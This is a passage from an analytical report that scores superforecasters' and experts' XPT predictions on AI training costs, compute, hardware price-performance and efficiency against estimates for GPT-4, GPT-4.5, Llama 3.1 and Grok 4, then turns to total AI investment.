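| GPT-4, rental cost | $71 million | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, rental cost | $46 million | 0.12 | −0.12 |

This good score depends on which disclosure is used and which costs are counted. Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million is a more direct disclosure than Meta's. Unless that figure included salaries and experiments, the outcome was outside the superforecasters' band before OpenAI began training GPT-4.5. GPT-4's estimated rental cost is right at the edge of the band. Llama would also fall outside the band if "experiment" included trial runs, because Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier of 2.2 would raise its cost to about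 $100 million in 2021 dollars.

Anthropic's disclosures give the forecasters some support. Dario Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", which is well within the band. Epoch AI also quotes him as saying that the company did not use a larger or more expensive model in training it, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had a much costlier unreleased model in mid-2024. This evidence doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose much costlier GPT-4.5 remained unreleased until February 2025.

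GPT-4.5 counts under the rules of Question 46 even though OpenAI had not released it by the deadline. The lack of a published training cost doesn't exclude it either, because a panel could settle the answer. In July 2023, Hadshar and FRI likewise relied on an outside estimate, Epoch AI's for GPT-4, when they described the forecast for 2024 as already inaccurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. FRI's announcement of the paper and its longer summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, give no result for training cost, so they provide no official figure to compare with Epoch AI's. The summary describes the AI questions as benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators", and the second group could include Question 46.

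The forecasting platform Metaculus resolved one year of its question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* at $178 million, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. If a panel settled on that amount for 2024, the forecasts would score better, but the superforecasters would still have been too low by a factor of about five and the experts by a factor of three, before any adjustment for inflation.

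### When spending passed the 2030 and 2050 forecasts

FRI asked how much would be spent on the largest experiment "by the end of" each year, so the answer is the highest cost up to that date. A smaller later run, such as GPT-5's, does not lower it.

The cost of training GPT-4.5 probably passed the median forecasts for both 2030 and 2050 within a single summer. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, about 63,000 chips at $2.12 per chip-hour, the run cost $3.2 million a day. The table lists each forecast in 2024 prices and shows when the cost would have reached it if training began in May 2024. The probabilities come from the same lognormal range for the total cost.

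| Forecast | In 2024 prices | Chance that GPT-4.5 cost more | When the run would have passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024, $70 million | $81 million | over 99% | late May or June 2024 |
| Superforecasters' median for 2030, $100 million | $116 million | 99% | June or early July 2024 |
| Experts' median for 2030, $180 million | $208 million | 90% | July or early August 2024 |
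| Superforecasters' median for 2050, $300 million | $347 million | 60% | mid-August to mid-September 2024 |
| Superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050, $1 billion | $1.16 billion | 1% to 2% | not passed |

The superforecasters' median for 2050 is the least certain entry, because GPT-4.5 may have fallen slightly short of it. The next candidate is Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train, or about $410 million in 2021 dollars, well above the forecast. A training run therefore probably passed the median less than two years after the tournament closed, or less than three years if Grok 4 was the first to do so.

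Only new evidence about past training runs could now make the 2030 forecasts right. A crash in AI investment, a ban on large training runs or a method that made training a hundred times cheaper would not change the existing record. For the superforecasters' $100 million to be correct, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 must each have cost less than about a third of what Epoch AI estimates, and no other run can have cost more than $100 million. For the experts' $180 million to be correct, both estimates would have to be about twice the true figure, which is less far-fetched but still unlikely.

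Training costs have not yet passed the top of the superforecasters' band for 2050, an amount that the typical superforecaster gave a 5% chance of being exceeded by then. In the series that Poleg charts, which runs to July 2026, the record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's study of training costs projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if growth continued at its past rate. In that case, costs would pass the top of the band more than twenty years before 2050.

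Spending growth is a better test of the long-range forecast than the level of spending, because it doesn't depend on the forecasters' starting estimate. Between GPT-4 (finished in August 2022) and Grok 4 (released in July 2025), the cost of the largest training run doubled about every 14 months after inflation. The superforecasters' predictions implied a doubling every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Three years is too short to determine the average over such a long period, and growth appears to have slowed towards the end, with Grok 4 costing only about a fifth more than GPT-4.5. But spending would have to stay almost flat for decades to bring average growth down to the forecast rate.

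### No change and the historical trend

Even the best possible forecast can miss badly, so it helps to compare forecasts with rules that require no expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared forecasts on its 38 resolved questions with two such rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. FRI found that individual forecasters beat neither, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly.

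Training costs change quickly, so a forecast of no change should do badly. Several XPT teams put the cost of the largest runs at the time at about $10 million, and one wrote that costs had been "stuck" there for years. A forecast that costs would stay at that level through the end of 2024 would have missed GPT-4.5's cost by 1.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 35. Both groups of forecasters did clearly better than this.

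For the trend, Hadshar cites an Epoch AI analysis by Ben Cottier, which found that the computing cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. That is about a tripling every year. One of the models that the teams placed near $10 million was PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022, 2.7 years before the deadline. Extending the trend from there gives

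$10 million × 10^(0.49 × 2.7) ≈ $210 million.

The interval for the growth rate gives a range of $100 million to $325 million. If $10 million was still the right figure when the tournament closed in October 2022, the same growth rate gives only $115 million. Any of these numbers would have been closer to GPT-4.5's training cost than either group's median.

| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Amount | Error against GPT-4.5 | Error against Llama 3.1 405B |
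|---|---|---|---|
| No change from $10 million | $10 million | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Superforecasters' median | $35 million | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Experts' median | $60 million | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| No change from GPT-4's rental cost | $71 million | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| Historical trend from $10 million | $210 million | 0.22 | −0.66 |

If only disclosed training runs count, extrapolating the trend does as badly as predicting no change, and the XPT forecasters easily beat both. Whether forecasters should have trusted the trend therefore depends on the same judgement about GPT-4.5 as the score does.

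Later work suggests somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI found that costs rose 2.4-fold a year across 45 models that were each among the ten largest when released. At that rate, a cost of $10 million in April 2022 would grow to about $106 million by the end of 2024, which is half the figure from the older trend but three times the superforecasters' median. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the cost measured at rental prices rose about 2.1-fold a year after inflation. So the forecasters who expected growth to slow were right about the direction.

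### What a forecaster could have known in October 2022

Cottier published the figure of 0.49 in 2023, so using it is hindsight in one sense, but a forecaster in 2022 could have reached nearly the same number from public information. Researchers found in 2022 that the compute in notable training runs had been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling each year, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting project. Cotra's 2020 report projected that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years from 2025, a fall by a factor of 1.32 a year. If that rate also applied before 2025, the cost of the largest run would rise by 4 / 1.32, or about threefold, each year. Starting from $10 million in April 2022, this gives $200 million by the end of 2024.

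Other public evidence pointed to a much lower answer. The same researchers found slower growth among the newest large models. An older, better-known OpenAI analysis from 2018 found that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, but that trend had plainly broken by 2022. One XPT team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to stay on that trend, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. That gap, a factor of forty or more, gave forecasters who knew of it some reason to distrust another extrapolation.

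The policy analysts Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also concluded that computing could not keep growing so rapidly for long. The two cost figures that the teams quoted would have supported the same view. Costs rose from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in May 2020 to about $10 million for PaLM in April 2022, which is only about 50% a year. A cautious reader who extended that growth to the end of 2024 would have forecast $30 million, close to the superforecasters' median of $35 million.

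OpenAI finished training GPT-4 two months before the tournament closed, but nobody outside the company could look up the cost. At rental prices, the training cost about $71 million in 2021 dollars, so the correct answer for 2024 was probably already at or above the top of the superforecasters' band while they were still submitting forecasts. Using an estimate of $50 million, Hadshar makes the milder point that the superforecasters' median was already substantially too low when they made it.

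A forecaster who knew GPT-4's cost and predicted no further growth would have had an error of 0.69, slightly smaller than the experts' error and much smaller than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters allowed for growth from $10 million to $35 million, a factor of 3.5, and the real increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was a factor of 4.9, so most of their 2024 error came from the starting figure. They can't fairly be blamed for not knowing a secret, but they knew from the rules that secret runs counted, and a wider upper range was the obvious way to allow for one.

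Epoch AI knew about GPT-4 when it projected training costs in 2023, but its projection was still too low. It estimated the largest run of that year at $61 million and, for its Direct Approach model, assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91.4% a year. One year's growth at those rates gives $82 million to $117 million for 2024. The top of that range is less than a third of Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI had a year more information than the XPT forecasters and was deliberately extrapolating past growth.

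### Ajeya Cotra's forecast of $1 billion

In 2020, Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run, in 2020 dollars, by 2025. According to Hadshar, Cotra reasoned that this spending fitted the growth in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, that companies such as Google could afford it, and that several of them would pay a few hundred million dollars for experiments that earned little at first. Cotra's conservative forecast was $300 million.

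Cotra became slightly less confident in August 2022. In 2023, Cotra again predicted that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. This prediction appeared in the Planned Obsolescence post that criticised the XPT forecasts for 2030 as massive underestimates.

No known training run reached the $1 billion that Cotra forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative described Grok 4 as the largest model known to Epoch AI when it opened a question on even larger runs. Grok 4's cost of $490 million is the highest Epoch AI has published for a model released by the end of 2025. Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of two, an error of −0.31. In 2020 dollars, Grok 4 cost about $394 million, which makes the factor 2.5 and the error −0.41. The outcome lies between Cotra's conservative forecast and the main one.

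"By 2025" could also mean before the year began. On that reading, the relevant run is GPT-4.5, which cost about $330 million in 2020 dollars, and Cotra's forecast, made more than four years ahead, was too high by a factor of three. This is the fairest comparison with the XPT, because it uses the same run and almost the same deadline. The superforecasters, forecasting 26 months ahead, were too low by a factor of ten, and the experts by a factor of nearly six.

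Cotra's expectations for the years in between were too high. The 2020 report called it "quite likely" that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of that year and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million, and the first run known to have come near $80 million was GPT-4, eight months after the end of 2021. The forecast deserves less credit when repeated in 2023 than when first made, because Epoch AI had a rough cost for GPT-4 by then. Two more years of growth at the historical rate from Epoch's figure of $61 million for 2023 would have given about $580 million for 2025, which is much closer to Grok 4's cost than $1 billion is.

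If a company secretly spent $700 million on a training run in 2024, Cotra's forecast was better than it now appears, and nearly right, while the superforecasters' was worse, with a median too low by a factor of 17.

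## Training compute, the price of computing and training efficiency

The superforecasters' median forecasts for spending and the price of computing imply that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much, so the compute forecast was about as wrong as the dollar forecast. The superforecasters also seem to have expected computing to cost several times more than it did, which should have made the compute forecast worse than the dollar forecast. But this overestimate happened to offset costs that a chip's retail price leaves out.

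### From dollars to operations

Multiplying $35 million by 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives an implied forecast of 2.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same price of computing, the experts' $60 million would buy 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The price of computing in this product depends on the working life and utilisation that FRI assumed for a chip, and Hadshar states neither figure. Cotra assumed a utilisation of about a third in 2020 and thought developers were reaching about half by 2022. The retail price overstates what large developers pay for chips, because they get a discount, but it leaves out what they pay for electricity, networking and buildings.

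Even with the right conversion, multiplying the group's median forecasts for spending and for FLOP per dollar may not give the forecasters' median expectation for compute. Suppose three forecasters expect spending of $20 million, $35 million and $100 million, and expect a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷, 2 × 10¹⁷ and 14 × 10¹⁷ FLOP respectively. They therefore expect compute of 1.4 × 10²⁵, 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 14 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the median is 1.4 × 10²⁵. Multiplying median spending by median FLOP per dollar gives 2.45 × 10²⁵, which is 75% higher than that median and matches none of the three forecasts.

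If spending and price are independent and roughly lognormal, a rough 90% band is about 6 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This combines the distances from each median to the ends of its own band, as for GPT-4.5's cost. The band should be wider if the same people expected both high spending and cheap computing.

### How much compute the largest runs used

The table compares the implied forecast with the largest runs whose compute is known or estimated. Errors are in orders of magnitude, as before.

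| Model | Training finished | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate | −0.09 |
| Gemini Ultra | by December 2023 | over 4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate | over 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | by July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's disclosure | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.5 | probably September 2024 | about 2.6 × 10²⁶ | calculated from chip-hours | 1.03 |
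| Grok 4 | by July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate | 1.31, but after the deadline |

The GPT-4.5 figure uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the cluster. About 63,000 H100s running for 122 days is 185 million chip-hours, and at 40% utilisation each chip-hour yields 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With utilisation between 30% and 50%, the 80% range is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bottom of that range is twice the top of the superforecasters' rough band.

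xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it could have been the largest run of 2024 if its training finished in time. It can't have used more than about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Epoch AI's reckoning, because Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at that size, as the largest known training run. Counting Grok 3 could therefore make the forecast look worse, but by a factor of two at most relative to the central figure for GPT-4.5.

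GPT-4 had already used about four fifths of the compute that the superforecasters' forecast implied while they were still submitting their answers. In effect, they allowed for growth of only about 20% over the next 28 months. They didn't know this, because the largest well-documented run they could look up was PaLM, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compared with PaLM, they were forecasting a tenfold increase. Quadrupling every year from PaLM, the rate that researchers had measured by 2022, would have given about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2024. That is 2.5 times lower than the figure for GPT-4.5, an error of 0.39 orders of magnitude.

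Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The record for training compute has risen more slowly since GPT-4. Grok 4 came just under three years after GPT-4 and used about 25 times as much compute, or about threefold growth a year. At fivefold a year, the record would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2025, four times the estimate for Grok 4. GPT-4 was probably well above the trend for its time, so measuring growth from there understates the longer-run rate. Growth may also have slowed, but with so few training runs near the record, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

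The superforecasters expected far slower growth than either figure. If spending doubles every 8.4 years and the price of computing halves every 4.1 years, compute grows by

2^(1/8.4 + 1/4.1) ≈ 1.29,

or 29% a year. Their median spending for 2030, about $100 million, would buy about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the price that rate implies. GPT-4.5 had about a three in four chance of having passed that in 2024, given the range above, and Grok 4 almost certainly had by July 2025.

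The superforecasters' median forecast for 2050 was $300 million, a cost that a training run probably passed in 2024. They also expected computing to become about 80 times cheaper by 2050, so their median implies a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 34 times Grok 4's estimated compute. Training compute would reach that level in the autumn of 2028 if it grew threefold a year from Grok 4, or in the autumn of 2027 if it grew fivefold a year. Both dates are more than twenty years earlier than the forecast.

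### Why compute and dollars missed by the same amount

Measured in orders of magnitude, the error in compute is the error in dollars plus the error in operations per dollar. For GPT-4.5, the compute error was 1.03 and the dollar error was between 0.99 and 1.06, depending on the adjustment for inflation, so there was almost no error in operations per dollar. At $2.12 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, OpenAI got about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, compared with the superforecasters' median of 7 × 10¹⁷.

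Llama 3.1 405B gives the same result, with 7.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar at $2 per chip-hour. The two figures are not independent, since both assume H100s at 40% utilisation and similar prices. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on older A100s, got only about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar at its estimated rental cost. This is why GPT-4 cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024 but fell just short of the compute their forecasts implied.

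The match is partly luck. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' price with a 2023 figure from Epoch AI of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times their forecast. An H100 bought for $30,000 would have to run at full speed for four years to deliver that many operations per dollar. Real training runs at perhaps 40% of full speed, which divides the figure by 2.5. Renting the same chip for four years at $2.12 an hour would cost about $74,000, which divides it by another 2.5, because the rent also covers electricity, buildings, idle time and the cloud company's profit. Together, these two adjustments reduce 4.2 × 10¹⁸ to 6.7 × 10¹⁷.

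If the superforecasters had correctly predicted Epoch AI's 2023 price of computing, their implied compute forecast would have been about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is within a factor of two of GPT-4.5's training compute, but only because far too many operations per dollar would have offset far too little spending.

### Whether the compute estimates are too high

Only Llama, of the five models in the table, has an official operation count, and Anthropic has given a reason to doubt outside estimates for the others. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-founder, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier.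 That figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

The statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting it, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion. Question 46 concerned the largest run, so a few exceptions would matter more than all the smaller models. The 10²⁶ threshold is also four times the superforecasters' implied figure for 2024, so a Claude model somewhat below it could still be well above the forecast, though McCandlish adds that many used considerably less.

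McCandlish's statement most weakens estimates that start from a model's benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI's for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had learned to get more from each operation than its competitors, that method would overestimate the compute used. The GPT-4.5 estimate starts from the size of a data centre and the length of a run, so a more efficient training method wouldn't make it wrong, though an error in either figure could.

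The forecast of 2.45 × 10²⁵ would match GPT-4.5's compute only if the estimate of that compute were 10.7 times too high. Even if OpenAI used only 40,000 chips for 90 days, the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges, utilisation would have to be 8%, which is far too low for ordinary training. For GPT-4.5 to fall to the top of the rough 90% band, 7 × 10²⁵, the estimate would have to be 3.8 times too high. With the same number of chips and days, that would require utilisation of about 23%. This is conceivable, but the chance of it is well under 1% if Epoch AI's ranges are sound.

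The median forecast was too low even if the estimates for secretive companies are wrong, because Meta's own figure for Llama is 55% above it. A forecast within a factor of two would still have been good. As with the dollar forecasts, the verdict on 2024 depends almost entirely on GPT-4.5, and possibly also on Grok 3.

The figure for Grok 4 is less certain. Epoch AI's two estimates, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is high even for ordinary training, and reinforcement learning is much less efficient. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. If it did not, the estimate of operations is probably too high or the estimate of chip-hours too low.

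| Assumption about Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 57% utilisation throughout, as Epoch AI's two figures imply | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% utilisation throughout | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Half at 40%, half on reinforcement learning at 10% | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Only the half at 40%, leaving out reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

The equal split is only an illustration, and leaving out reinforcement learning would be hard to defend, since the model learns from it and the developer pays for it. But Grok 4 and GPT-4 had different mixtures of training, because GPT-4 came before developers did much reinforcement learning. Grok 4's training compute would have to be about one-twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate to match the superforecasters' figure for 2024, and none of these choices about what to count would reduce it by nearly that much.

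Anthropic's statement may matter more for forecasts of the next few years. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, but most of the 2026 models from one leading developer turned out to be below that line. If developers have found cheaper ways to improve their models, a forecaster who simply extends past growth in compute could now overestimate it, which is the opposite of the superforecasters' mistake.

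### Question 47: the price of computing

On the published conversion, the superforecasters were wrong about the price of computing within months. Their 90% band for the end of 2024 was 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Hadshar noted in July 2023 that Epoch AI's estimate of the current figure, 4.2 × 10¹⁸, was already outside the band. The estimate was 2.8 times the top of the band and six times the median, an error of 0.78 orders of magnitude. FRI asked for the lowest price "by the end of" 2024, so a later rise in prices could not have brought the result back inside the band.

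The error was probably larger by the deadline. In a personal follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar cites an Epoch AI finding that the price-performance of the best chips improves by 0.1 orders of magnitude each year. One more year at that rate gives about 5.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar and an error of 0.88. Hadshar extrapolated to about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. At the rate of improvement the superforecasters expected, computing would not have reached the price Epoch AI reported in 2023 until about 2035.

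The published comparison leaves unclear whether both figures allow for chips running below full speed. If FRI allowed for this and Epoch AI's 4.2 × 10¹⁸ did not, part of the sixfold gap comes from the difference in method rather than from forecasting error. The price of 1 GFLOPS that the superforecasters would have had in mind can be calculated from 7 × 10¹⁷, but the result depends on the assumptions used. An H100 at $30,000 costs about 3 cents per GFLOPS at 16-bit precision.

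| Assumed lifetime and utilisation | Implied forecast, per GFLOPS | Forecast relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years at one third of full speed | 4.5 cents | 1.5 times too high |
| 3 years at half speed | 6.8 cents | 2.2 times too high |
| 3 years at full speed | 13.5 cents | 4.5 times too high |
| 4 years at full speed | 18 cents | 6 times too high |

The forecast was too pessimistic in every case, but the error could be small (a price 50% too high) or large (a price six times too high). Scoring the original answers in dollars per GFLOPS, which are in FRI's released data, would be fairer than scoring the converted figure. It would still require choosing a numerical precision, because chips perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. There is little doubt that the forecast was too pessimistic, since several forecasters had started from outdated chip prices, and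 one team remarked that some of its members were predicting prices higher than those already available.

Cotra's estimates of how much computing a dollar buys also depended heavily on the accounting. In 2020, Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, lower than the superforecasters' median for 2024. Cotra raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in August 2022, for three reasons that Hadshar quotes. The A100 was two to three times better value than the chip in the original calculation, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price Cotra had used, and utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half. Together, these changes multiply the estimate by 6 to 13.5, which is consistent with Cotra's 9.5-fold increase.

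Only the better chip would change the answer to Question 47. Without the bulk discount, Cotra's 2022 forecast is 1.3 × 10¹⁸ to 1.9 × 10¹⁸, near the top of the superforecasters' range. Cotra's original figure was much closer to Epoch AI's than the superforecasters' was, but less of that difference came from better hardware forecasting than it appears from the headline numbers.

The superforecasters did better on how quickly the price of computing falls. Their band for the time it takes to halve was 2.6 to 7.5 years. Epoch AI's rate of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year halves the price every 3 years, which is inside the band. The largest AI supercomputers have improved at nearly the same rate. Their performance has risen 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost has doubled each year, so performance per dollar has grown about 25% a year, which halves the price every 3.1 years. Cottier and colleagues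 used a faster rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 2.2 years, which is just outside the band. The forecast is for 2050, so it can't be scored yet, but it could easily turn out right, which is hard to say of the forecast for spending.

### Question 48: training efficiency

The superforecasters expected the compute needed for a fixed result on ImageNet to halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, which would improve efficiency about 13-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for vision models has halved every 0.75 years, a pace that would improve efficiency about 256-fold over the same six years. The difference would be 1.3 orders of magnitude, larger than the superforecasters' error on spending in 2024. The forecast cannot be scored yet, because the period it covers has not ended and Epoch AI's estimate describes an older trend.

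The forecasters also did not have access to this trend, which comes from a paper that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published in December 2022, after the tournament had closed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that efficiency had improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Hadshar's post gives their 80% interval as 0.35 to 0.75, but another copy of the post gives 0.21 to 0.65. The superforecasters' band, 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, lies below both intervals. The experts' band reached 0.23, so it slightly overlaps the second interval but lies below the first.

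The forecasters' best evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. The best of them, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. Many participants extended that rate, and others expected it to slow. Some of the latter thought researchers cared more about accuracy and scale than about training efficiency, or that a good classifier must need some minimum amount of computation. Others expected such rapid growth to revert to the mean. The median forecast was a halving every 1.6 years, or 19 months, which was a cautious reading of the evidence.

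The reference figures in the original source for scoring the 2024 forecast were last updated in May 2019, according to one team, and there is no sign that anybody had updated them again by the end of 2024. A judge who simply read the table would probably still get 44, and forecasts that extrapolated the trend would be scored as much too high.

| Way of answering Question 48 for the end of 2024 | Improvement over AlexNet |
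|---|---|
| Last published figure, from May 2019 | 44-fold |
| One team's extrapolation of the 2012–2019 trend | 382-fold |
| The same trend, extended from May 2019 | about 900-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, extended from May 2019 | about 7,800-fold |

The team's 382 is lower than the 900 because the team allowed for only four years of growth after the last measurement, but the deadline was more than five and a half years after that measurement. The values in the table span more than two orders of magnitude, mostly because nobody kept measuring. Another team noticed newer ImageNet models that seemed to reach good accuracy with far less computation than EfficientNet. Those figures were for processing an image, though, and a model that needs little computation for that may still need a lot for training. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives no result for this question or Question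 47 in its summary of the first 38 resolved questions.

Language models offer more recent evidence about efficiency, but the quantity measured is different. An ImageNet comparison holds the data and target accuracy fixed, while developers of language models also improve their data, change what the model is for, and borrow techniques from competitors, and no single test score captures the result. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, outperformed the original GPT-4 with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a sixth of what GPT-4 used. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 halved about every 11 months, counting from the end of GPT-4's training, or every 8 months, counting from its release. The true improvement was somewhat faster because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, but GPT-4 may not have been very compute-efficient for its time, which would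 make progress look faster than it was.

A second comparison uses McCandlish's disclosure that some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A fivefold reduction within 17 months means that the compute needed halved at least every 7 months. If Grok 4 used only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute needed halved at least every 15 months, which is still faster than the 19 months superforecasters predicted for ImageNet. This difference shouldn't count against their forecast, because FRI asked them about image classification.

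Hadshar expected the superforecasters to do better than Cotra on efficiency and worse on everything else. Cotra had assumed that compute requirements would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, expecting slower progress towards transformative AI than on narrow tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Hadshar's comparison, argued that measuring savings on existing benchmarks misses new methods that make entirely new abilities possible. Hadshar gave more weight to Cotra's argument and settled on a halving time of 1.3 to 2.3 years. Both language-model comparisons suggest that this halving time was too long, at least for the kind of progress developers have made since 2022.

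The superforecasters' medians imply that from 2024 to 2030 spending would rise 2.9-fold, computing would become 2.8 times cheaper, and a given result on ImageNet would need 13 times less compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, efficiency accounts for more than half of the combined gain. The superforecasters therefore expected AI developers to make progress mainly by using compute more efficiently, with only modest increases in budgets. Developers have spent far more than the superforecasters expected and, if language models are any guide, have also improved efficiency faster.

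## What was forecast and what happened to total AI investment

None of the AI questions that FRI has described covered total investment in AI. Question 46 concerned only the largest single experiment, so it can't be used to score the superforecasters or the experts on the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies now spend on AI each year. FRI also asked a few broader economic questions, two of which overlap with AI spending.

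### The broader economic questions

The Forecasting Research Institute lists "US computer R&D spending" and "the percentage of US GDP from software and information services" among the questions due in 2030, but its review of the first results gives no medians for either. The full wording and the individual forecasts are in its *xpt-lib* data. Official US figures show which way spending is moving, but without the medians they can't show whether the forecasts are on track.

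"Computer R&D" could mean research by computer manufacturers alone, or it could include software and cloud companies, which do most of the work on AI. The closest official series is for software investment, which covers the software that businesses buy or write for their own use. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product* (2026), this investment rose from $674.5 billion in 2022 to $857.8 billion in 2025, both in 2017 dollars, or 8.3% a year, much faster than the economy as a whole. AI might explain part of the increase in growth from 6.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in 2025, but growth was even higher in 2022, at 14.9%, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year.

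The share of GDP from software and information services has moved much less. Metaculus' *What percent of total GDP will software and information services contribute to* (2021) resolved at 3.13% for the third quarter of 2022, below the 3.29% its forecasters had expected. The same question had resolved at 3.218% for the third quarter of 2021, so the share fell slightly over the year. The figure depends heavily on which industries are counted. In a table of US industry shares carried by Istinomjer (2025), a Bosnian fact-checking site, the whole information sector, which also includes telephone companies and broadcasters, made up 5.0% to 5.5% of GDP in each of eight periods, while publishing and software together made up 1.2% to 1.5%.

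Forecasters on Metaculus' *What percent will software and information services contribute to US GDP* expect 6.13% in the last quarter of 2030, with a range of 4.4% to 8.48%. To reach 6.13%, the share would have to grow by about 8.5% a year from its 2022 level, if the definition is unchanged. This gives some idea of what a forecaster who expects an AI boom might enter, though it isn't an XPT forecast.

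Even a very large boom in AI investment could leave this share almost unchanged. An industry's share of GDP depends on its value added, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other industries. When a cloud company spends $10 billion on imported chips, its investment rises by $10 billion, but the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. It affects the share later, if customers pay for what the chips produce. A forecaster could therefore be right about the 2030 share and badly wrong about AI investment, or the reverse.

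FRI also asked about labour force participation in rich countries, and about the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median probability of such growth as 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts. It is too early to score this forecast, but it is relevant to how long AI spending can keep growing.

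### The record of spending

Three series measure the growth of AI investment, and adding them together would count some money more than once. For example, an investor could put $1 billion into an AI developer, the developer could spend it on renting chips from a cloud company, and the cloud company could use the rent to pay for the data centre. The same $1 billion would then appear in the three series as private investment, compute spending and capital spending.

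| Series | What it includes | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | money that investors put into privately held companies | $130 billion | – | – |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | buildings, power equipment, chips and networks, including some for uses other than AI | – | up about 70% | similar growth expected |
| OpenAI's compute spending | cloud computing for research, training and serving users | about $6.8 billion | $16 billion | $50 billion expected |

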